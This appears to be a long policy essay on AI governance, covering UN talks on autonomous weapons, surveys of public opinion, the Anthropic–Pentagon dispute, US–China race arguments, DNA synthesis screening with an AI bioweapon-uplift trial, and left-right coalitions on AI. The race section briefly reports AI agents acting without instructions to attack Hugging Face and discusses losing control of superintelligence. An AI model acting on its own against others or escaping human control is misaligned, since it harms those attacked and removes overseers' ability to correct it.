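In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave their expert group ten days of meetings a year and no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The group finished on 5 September 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch (2026) called "significantly watered down". The decision then passed to the convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years.

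The conference ran from 16 to 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and on the last night negotiators argued for hours over a few words. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the final mandate asks governments to develop an instrument within two years. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

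Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have agreed for the first time to produce an instrument, but the two states that did most to weaken the mandate can veto that instrument.

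Campaigners can get round the veto with a treaty written outside the UN process. Countries frustrated by slow talks on landmines wrote the Ottawa Convention this way, and Reuters reports that some observers want to do the same for autonomous weapons. The United States never ratified that convention, but WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty can therefore influence states that stay outside it, perhaps by making a weapon disreputable. But landmines were an old weapon of modest value to a great power, and generals may be much less willing to give up autonomous weapons if they expect them to decide battles.

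### How firm is the public's opposition?

Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that a December 2018 Ipsos poll in 26 countries found 61% of respondents opposed to lethal autonomous weapons and 22% in favour. The campaign against these weapons paid for the poll, but an academic survey had also found majority opposition in the United States. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, found that most Americans opposed the weapons, including most military personnel. She asked respondents how they felt without giving them a scenario, then invited them to explain in their own words.

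Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that public opposition to autonomous weapons might weaken in a real debate. In survey experiments published in 2016, he asked one group of Americans about the weapons without giving any context, and 48% opposed them, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other groups read the same question with added context, which for some was that the weapons would protect American troops, and for others that they worked better, or no better, than the alternatives. Respondents were more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect troops, and more willing to develop them when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to claim that the weapons violate the public conscience.

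Carpenter replied in Duck of Minerva (2016), a blog on international relations, that the survey had tested only considerations that favour the weapons. No group read that the robots had malfunctioned or killed civilians. She also argued that conscience is supposed to resist appeals to self-interest, so the plain question measures it better than one that includes such an appeal. By her reading, 50% of respondents still opposed the weapons after reading the favourable scenarios. If so, the scenarios mostly persuaded people who had been undecided.

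Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, conceded that frames hostile to autonomous weapons would probably raise opposition. He left them out because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed, and he wanted to know how easily they would change their minds. He also said he had not measured the public conscience directly. He used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country. The sampling matters less for comparisons between groups, because he assigned respondents to groups at random.

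Despite their disagreement, the two agree that most people dislike these weapons when they first hear of them, and that many have thought about them so little that a sentence of context can change their answer. A campaigner can count on the first reaction, but a defence minister can probably weaken it by saying that the other side already has such weapons.

Later experiments support this. *AI on the Battlefield?* tested 2,500 Americans and, according to its abstract, found that news of rivals or allies developing the weapons raised support for them but did not change support for global cooperation to limit military AI. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected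 answers similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

Defenders of autonomous weapons often blame Hollywood for the opposition to them. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this in a study published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they had science fiction in mind, and half answered afterwards. Some versions of the survey also used the phrase "killer robots", and others did not. Neither the films nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

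People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if the film questions came first. But they chose to watch those films, and may differ from other people in other ways. In the overall comparison, with about 500 people in each half, a difference of less than roughly six percentage points would usually not be statistically significant, so the study rules out a large effect of science fiction but not a small one. It is still evidence against the charge that campaigners created the opposition by choosing a frightening name.

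### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Until 2026 most of this debate was between governments and non-profits. Early that year the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, an AI company that had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

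The Pentagon denied planning to do either of these things, but objected to a private supplier deciding what the armed forces may do with a tool they have bought. Amodei wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to power them. He therefore objected to using them now, whereas Stop Killer Robots wants a permanent ban on weapons that target people.

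On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

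Both sides appealed to national security. Anthropic said that an unreliable weapon endangers the soldiers who use it, and the department treated the company's refusal as a danger to national security. A voter who believes that AI is a weapon could accept either argument, because she might want the manufacturer to be careful or might not want it to tell the army what to do.

Proposals in Congress have been narrower. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three House members, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to deny federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill of March 2026 also covers nuclear launch, and would require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills. Limits on nuclear launch are easier to agree on than limits on lethal force, since no president gains by giving up the decision to launch,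 while a missile-defence system may have only seconds to react and a jammed drone cannot receive its operator's authorisation.

American diplomats have opposed even mild steps at the UN. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167–5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, and the United States was one of the five countries opposed, according to the UN's account of the session.

### The race with China

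Calling AI a weapon suggests an arms race as much as it suggests arms control. Governments have limited weapons by treaty before, but they have usually built the weapons they feared their enemies would build. Americans who favour autonomous weapons already make the arms-race argument. Good Authority reports that when Carpenter asked them why, they spoke of "our troops" and of robot arms races, and rarely of sparing foreign civilians.

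The argument for racing China runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will give a decisive military advantage to whoever leads in it.
2. China will go on developing it whatever the United States does.
3. No inspector could confirm that China had stopped.
4. A world in which China leads would be worse for Americans, and for free countries generally, than one in which the United States leads.
5. Therefore the United States should not slow down.

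Much of the argument depends on the third step, because autonomy is mostly software. A drone that needs human approval for each strike can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. A treaty would then restrain only the countries that keep their promises. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the general point in November 2026, when he warned against "quoting laws to men with swords".

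Warnings about extinction can strengthen the national security argument for building AI quickly. AI powerful enough to end humanity would also be powerful enough to win a war, so an American who believes the warnings has more reason to fear that China will build it first and with less care. On this view, if the United States slowed down, the danger would remain and Washington would lose what influence it has over that danger. Advocates of a pause have to answer this point, because listing the dangers again only gives people more reason to fear coming second.

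One reply is to dispute the second step. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian, says that China expressed support for a new protocol, or openness to one, in Geneva in November, and that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week. According to the report, Russia led the obstruction and the United States hesitated. China may have risked little by signalling willingness, since it could expect Russia to block the text anyway. The only way to test that willingness is to offer terms, but Washington preferred non-binding guidelines.

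A deeper objection to racing is that a country wins only if it can control what it builds. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an American one would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. AI agents can act without instructions, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Supporters of racing tend to assume that owning a superintelligence will mean controlling it, as with the atomic bomb, but a bomb does nothing until someone uses it.

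An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. Suppose racing raises the American chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%, and the gap in value between an American and a Chinese victory is one unit. Losing control of AI is a disaster whoever causes it. Suppose its probability is 1% if the United States paces itself and higher if it races. The table shows how much worse than a Chinese victory the disaster must be for pacing to be the better choice.

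| Chance of losing control if the US races | Disaster must be worse than a Chinese victory by |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 19 units |
| 5% | about 4 units |
| 10% | 1.5 units |

Someone who equates loss of control with extinction will rate the disaster at well over 19 units, and should choose pacing even in the first row. Racing is the better choice for anyone who thinks haste adds no risk, however terrible the disaster would be. The dispute is therefore more about how much danger speed adds, which nobody has measured, than about how bad extinction or Chinese dominance would be. The calculation also assumes that China keeps its pace. If both countries slowed together, the United States would keep its even chance and give up nothing, but this again requires a way to check that China had slowed.

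The argument that nobody can win an AI arms race, because nobody can control the result, is much weaker for drones than for superintelligence. An army whose drones sometimes kill the wrong people may still win its war, so the case for restraint on autonomous weapons has to rest on the civilians who die. Armies have usually responded to a dangerous new weapon by building a better one, and a campaigner who uses killer robots to illustrate extinction risk invites the same response.

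## The pathogen argument: biosecurity as the concrete case for action

Biosecurity advocates asked Congress to make pandemics a national priority before AI was part of their argument, and Congress mostly declined to fund the effort. In *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel led by former politicians, proposed spending about $10 billion a year to "effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030". It argued that this was more achievable than landing on the moon had been in 1961, and it called pandemics an "existential threat", a phrase that AI campaigners now use.

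A second campaign, Guarding Against Pandemics, had a narrower aim. It wanted Congress to approve the full $30 billion that President Biden had proposed for faster detection of new viruses, better treatments and vaccines, and domestic supplies of protective equipment, as Common Dreams reported in August 2021. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried founded and funded the campaign, and his brother Gabe ran it, according to InfluenceWatch.

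### A popular cause that Congress did not fund

By then, Democrats in Congress were reportedly considering a cut of $25 billion (Common Dreams, *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness*, 2021). The Build Back Better bill ended up with $2.7 billion for pandemic preparation, or 9% of the request (IFP, *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding*), and never became law. Biden tried again in March 2022 with a budget that included $40 billion for vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures (White House, *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*, 2022), but Congress did not provide that either. In December 2022 Congress passed a version of the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which did more to reorganise federal responsibilities than to fund new ones.

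The economic case for pandemic preparedness was strong. A letter to Congress published by the Big Cities Health Coalition, *Coalition Strongly Supports Comprehensive Funding for Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*, put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at roughly $16 trillion. A pandemic of that size every 30 years would cost an average of over $500 billion a year. The administration's plan would have cost $18 billion a year, less than the country spends on missile defence. On those figures, the plan would have paid for itself if it prevented about 3.5% of the expected loss.

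According to The American Prospect, the effort failed because pandemic prevention had no constituency of its own. Some specialists told the magazine that this might even help, since $30 billion was less than 1% of a $3.5 trillion bill and could pass unnoticed. But when party leaders had to bring the bill under a ceiling, they could cut an item that few voters would miss. Gabe Bankman-Fried, in *Prepare for the Next Pandemic Today*, complained that "you can't take a photo-op in front of a pandemic that's never happened". Build Back Better collapsed mainly over its size and cost, so its collapse is weak evidence that pandemic prevention lacked political support. The cut from $30 billion is stronger evidence, because it came while the bill was still being negotiated.

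The campaign also depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished when his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. The campaign's claim that voters overwhelmingly supported the funding may well have been true, but voters can support funding without considering it a priority. Many biosecurity advocates have since concentrated on calling for a rule that would require companies that make DNA to order to check what they sell and to whom, which would cost the Treasury little.

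### How AI joined the argument

Published information is not enough to make a pathogen, because much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice, usually beside someone who already has it. Advocates worry that an AI model could stand in for that expert by answering a novice's questions and diagnosing mistakes. This uplift should be measured by how much better novices do with the model than with only an ordinary internet connection.

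Amodei made this argument to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said that models could already supply some of the knowledge that would-be attackers lack, and that within two or three years they might supply all of it, which would let many more people attempt a large-scale biological attack. Unlike the one-sentence statement on extinction, his warning included a mechanism and a timeframe, so researchers could test it.

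The idea of screening DNA orders predates Amodei's warning. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private groups began looking for ways to prevent misuse. Suppliers that screen orders check each sequence against those known to be dangerous and verify that the customer is legitimate. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, though they count reports and letters as well as bills and executive orders. Senators introduced two screening bills in the week before Amodei testified, so his testimony cannot have prompted them.

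In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that told the government to reduce the misuse of synthetic DNA. It also required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests, including any that measured how much a model could help with biological weapons. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement, but that May he signed his own order asking for stronger DNA screening. The demand on DNA suppliers therefore survived the change of government better than the one on AI companies.

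By June 2026 the AI companies were campaigning for DNA screening. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) was one of the think tanks that organised it. Other signatories included former national security officials; the head of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier; and Sayash Kapoor, who rejects probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy.

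The signatories could agree because they claimed little about AI. They wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI" and that the evidence on present dangers was "genuinely mixed". In the headline of the article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, they warn that AI is making bioweapons "too easy" to design and create, a much stronger claim than the one they signed. Later that month, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) cited the open letter in a letter to the White House science office, warning that malicious actors could use advances in AI to develop dangerous pathogens.

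The letter also proposed no requirements for the AI companies, because the rule would bind DNA suppliers. The suppliers that signed had a commercial interest too, since those that already screen compete with firms that save money by not screening. Neither interest makes screening a bad idea, but the AI chief executives' signatures don't show that they would accept equally firm rules on their own models.

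### Where the screening rules stand

| Date | Measure | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Health department guidance | DNA suppliers, voluntarily | Later guidance has replaced it |
| April 2024 | White House screening framework | Recipients of federal research money | Replaced in November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Senate bill S. 3741 | All DNA suppliers | Not passed |
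| November 2026 | National screening policy | Recipients of federal life-sciences money | In full force from October 2027 |

The November policy came 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it is stricter than the OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which it replaces. Grant holders must buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from funding for up to five years. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory.

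But it doesn't cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. A terrorist is also unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen everyone, but they are not required to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

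S. 3741, a bipartisan bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would close this gap. It would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Penalties would reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to Fleetwood's hostile commentary, *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*. The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

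Even a complete American law would leave much of the world uncovered. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Mehta and Hopkins reply that foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to Americans, who buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that the law could plausibly affect about half of global orders. Monrad and colleagues (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that their organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

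### Can a chatbot make a novice dangerous?

The best public test of Amodei's warning took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025, just as the two-year period he had given ended. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

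Participants worked without human help for eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, which was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Four people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

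AI users did better on some other measures. Of the AI users, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and AI users became less convinced over time that the models were helping them.

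Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest reduction, no effect and more than a doubling. In the model, the probability that AI helps at all was about 86%.

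The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help, but much better evidence against a very large effect. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Fewer did, and at the observed rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Experts and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted completion rates of 12% and 27%, so they overestimated how many novices would finish and probably how much AI would help them.

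The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, whose leaders signed the screening letter. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither controlled the design. A dramatic result would have suited Sentinel Bio's campaign better than this one did.

The trial's results are hard to apply to a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, so their success rates may be higher than real attackers would achieve. The researchers also assigned people to try, so they could not measure whether AI leads more people to begin. If it does, the number of successful attackers could rise even if each one's chance of success stayed the same.

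### What is known about 2026 models

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The newest models they tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only in the last weeks of the trial. Models have improved a great deal since, and people have become better at using them. The trial can show that high scores on biology tests did not translate into much practical help for novices in mid-2025, but not that this is still true. Repeating it with current models would tell us more than further benchmarks, but no repeat seems to have been published.

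Developers have meanwhile classified their models as a precaution. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. These decisions set protections under uncertainty and do not measure uplift. Opus 4 was also among the models in the trial. The trial's result does not conflict with Anthropic's decision, because a company may reasonably take precautions against an effect that later turns out to be small.

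Anthropic went further in June 2026, when its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a document on the models' abilities and risks, said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Unlike the trial, this is evidence about a 2026 model, but it concerns groups with money and skills, not novices. It is also a company's judgement of its own product, without the protections that the public version has. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has published an outside review of the biological section of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. More reviews of that kind would make such statements easier to trust.

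If Anthropic is right, the evidence that current models help attackers is strongest for those whom DNA screening is least likely to stop. A well-funded state programme may be able to make its own DNA, while a lone novice would probably have to order it. Screening is still useful because it would stop a novice whether or not AI had helped him. But Anthropic's finding is a better argument for safeguards on models than for the screening law that its chief executive asked Congress to pass.

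### Why security officials and conservatives listen

Governments have planned for biological attacks by terrorists and hostile states for decades, but they have never faced an enemy like a superintelligence. Existing agencies can also handle the work, with NIST testing screening software, the Commerce Department writing the rules, and the FBI investigating suspicious orders. A legislator can vote for screening without having an opinion on whether AI could escape human control, and can explain the vote to constituents in a sentence.

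Advocates also adapt their language to their audience. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) praised the Trump administration's "decisive leadership" and presented screening as a way to keep America's "biotechnology edge". Cotton promised "American leadership in biosecurity". The House Science Committee's September hearing, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026), was subtitled "Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race". These texts present safety and competition with China as mutually supportive goals, whereas a pause in AI development puts them in conflict.

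The Trump administration also had its own biosecurity agenda. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*). Conservatives who suspect that COVID-19 came from a laboratory already regarded engineered pathogens as a danger, without prompting from AI companies. Mehta and Hopkins add that federal agents' discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, led to calls for tighter rules.

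Support on the right has limits. Fleetwood portrays S. 3741 as a federal takeover of the genetic material needed for vaccines as well as for viruses. Republicans who do worry about pathogens may still want AI to develop quickly. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) describes a December 2025 hearing at which the Texas Republican Dan Crenshaw said that members had talked a lot about "scary things" and asked how AI could help identify biological risks. Because AI can also help detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, a legislator may take the threat of engineered pathogens as a reason to build more AI, which is a weakness of the pathogen argument for anyone who wants AI itself restrained.

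### The objection from open models

Defenders of open-weight models have reason to fear the pathogen argument. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and cut off suspicious users, but the developer of an open model can do neither once people have downloaded it. Advocates could therefore use a finding that models give dangerous biological help to argue for banning open release. Such a ban would do serious harm to researchers and small companies, and so far the only public evidence from novices is one trial, in which the effect was uncertain and probably modest. That trial is especially relevant to open models because its participants used models without safety classifiers.

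The reply is that release is irreversible. If a government waits for proof of large uplift, the model may already be on thousands of computers, and the government can no longer withdraw it. A 2.6-fold increase, the top of the trial's interval, would also matter if a single success could start a pandemic. But irreversibility alone would justify blocking every open model forever, since nobody can prove that a model is harmless. It is a better argument for biological testing before release, with a stated threshold, than for a general ban. The threshold would have to be based on how much help a model gives beyond what the internet and existing open models already provide.

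Both sides can support screening in the meantime because it restricts access to DNA rather than to AI models. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a group known for releasing open models, signed the June letter. So did Ben Brooks of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wrote that it united "some unusual bedfellows", according to Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). They could sign without conceding that open models are dangerous. That agreement may not last. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools are making it easier to design sequences that evade screening based on lists. If screening software fails to keep up, pressure to restrict the models will return.

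## How alliances across left and right are built, and where they split

Rival AI companies and some of their critics could sign the June 2026 letter on DNA screening together because it required little of any of them. Campaigners who want limits on AI itself have used a similar method to unite the populist right with the progressive left. They find a demand that each partner can support for its own reasons, and keep the text short so there is little to object to. They then recruit signatories whose names together will make news, and show the list to legislators who are afraid to take the position alone.

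Partners in an alliance don't have to agree on why they support a demand. A bishop may oppose AI teachers because he thinks children need human care, while a union official may oppose them because her members need jobs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Such an agreement can break down when someone has to apply it to a case where the reasons conflict.

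Unlikely pairs of names attract coverage that another warning from a computer scientist might not. When the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban superintelligence in October 2025, Transformer ran the headline *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, and Bloomberg ran *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

The list can also protect politicians. A Republican accused of helping the Democrats by supporting AI regulation can answer that Bannon signed too. But the list doesn't show how many voters would follow Bannon on this issue.

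### The Senate vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the clause, as did 260 state legislators. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended the right of states to govern themselves.

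Other opponents wanted to protect particular state laws. Parents' groups wanted to keep state protections for children online. Musicians wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a performer's voice from AI imitation. Safety organisations wanted states to be able to regulate frontier developers while Congress did nothing. Removing one clause would give all three groups what they wanted. They also didn't have to agree on a replacement, which makes it easier to build an alliance against a bill than for one.

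Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, came close to splitting the opposition. She and Ted Cruz, who led the effort to pass the moratorium in the Senate, agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. The exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which critics said made the exemptions nearly worthless. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, saying the moratorium could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

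The Alliance for Secure AI, a new group, began advertising the day before the vote, too late to have decided it. The group spent a six-figure sum on two advertisements aimed at Washington, with different messages for different audiences, according to QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). In one, Cruz asks Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity".

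The tally exaggerates the alliance's strength. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his compromise collapsed, and other senators had little reason to defend a measure that was bound to fail. Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans for a majority. A few committed conservatives mattered more than broad conservative support, which helps explain why organisers try so hard to recruit on the right.

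The dispute continued after the victory. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. In autumn 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety* that he saw signs that supporters of a moratorium would try again before the new Congress met.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Prince Harry and Steve Bannon both endorsed the Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and keep the system under control, as well as "strong public buy-in".

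Doubts among either the public or scientists could therefore keep the ban in place, even if the other group were satisfied. But the text does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. Broad consensus could mean 60% of researchers or 95%, and public buy-in could be measured by a poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress.

This vagueness makes the statement easier to sign. People who hope for safe superintelligence in 20 years can support it as a delay, and people who think machines should never surpass humans can support it because they expect its conditions never to be met. The two groups would disagree only if scientists began to say they had solved the problem.

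A short preamble lists reasons for concern, including economic obsolescence, lost liberty and dignity, national security and extinction, so most signatories can find one they share. It doesn't address what the United States should do if China refuses to stop, a question that would probably have divided them.

At the launch, the signatories included

- the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck;
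- Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, both former national security officials;
- Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI;
- five Nobel laureates;
- Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of Trump.

The alliance had reached part of Trump's base but not the officials who make his AI policy. Transformer took Moore's signature as evidence of concern on the religious right, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described growing unease about AI among some of Trump's ardent supporters. But Transformer also pointed out that the White House was moving the other way. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI.

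The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day, according to the Future of Life Institute, and 71,390 by late July 2026, over twice as many as the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The institute invited anyone to sign, so the total mostly reflects the campaign's reach and is weak evidence of what share of experts, or of conservatives, want a ban.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

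A demand to ban superintelligence gives legislators no guidance on chatbots for children or on layoffs. The Future of Life Institute helped produce a much longer text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a coalition announced on 4 March 2026. Participants had finalised it at a January meeting in New Orleans, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The organisers deliberately left out industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Musk, and invited unions, religious groups and other civil-society organisations.

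The exclusion seems to have applied to drafting but not to signing. By July, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, along with Yoshua Bengio, Bannon and Rice.

The declaration has 34 principles in five groups, covering human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, the defence of human experience, personal freedom, and companies' responsibility for harm. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* highlights three measures, which would bar AI systems from ever becoming legal persons, require companies to label AI-generated content, and expose executives to criminal charges if their products caused serious harm.

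These measures appeal to different partners. Labels would help actors whose faces and voices AI can copy, for example, and a ban on legal personhood suits religious believers who think humans have a unique moral status. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association all signed. Beck signed too, along with the progressive group Public Citizen and the former presidential candidate Ralph Nader. More than 40 organisations supported the declaration at launch. By July, 313 organisations and 908 individuals had signed.

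The statement on superintelligence was short enough for its signatories to share the whole demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* works more like a trade, in which each partner gets the principles it cares about and tolerates the rest. This is possible because signatories agree only with "the spirit of the following principles", and none has promised to defend any particular one. A senator therefore can't tell from the list of signatories whether the teachers' union would fight for criminal liability, or a church for content labels.

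### What each partner wants

The partners also campaign separately. In March 2026 conservative groups formed their own alliance to "prioritize the interests of children, workers, and creators", according to Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*. Those priorities could attract both a teachers' union and a Republican senator, but they do not include the risk of extinction.

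The last column below suggests an offer that might satisfy each partner and so draw it away from the others.

| Partner | Examples | What it wants | Offer that might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Limits on AI that people may be unable to control | Strong federal rules for frontier models, even if they override state laws |
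| Unions | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, National Nurses United | Secure jobs and a say in how employers use AI | Bargaining rights over AI at work |
| Faith groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association | Protection of human dignity, family and community | Limits on AI companions; no legal personhood for AI |
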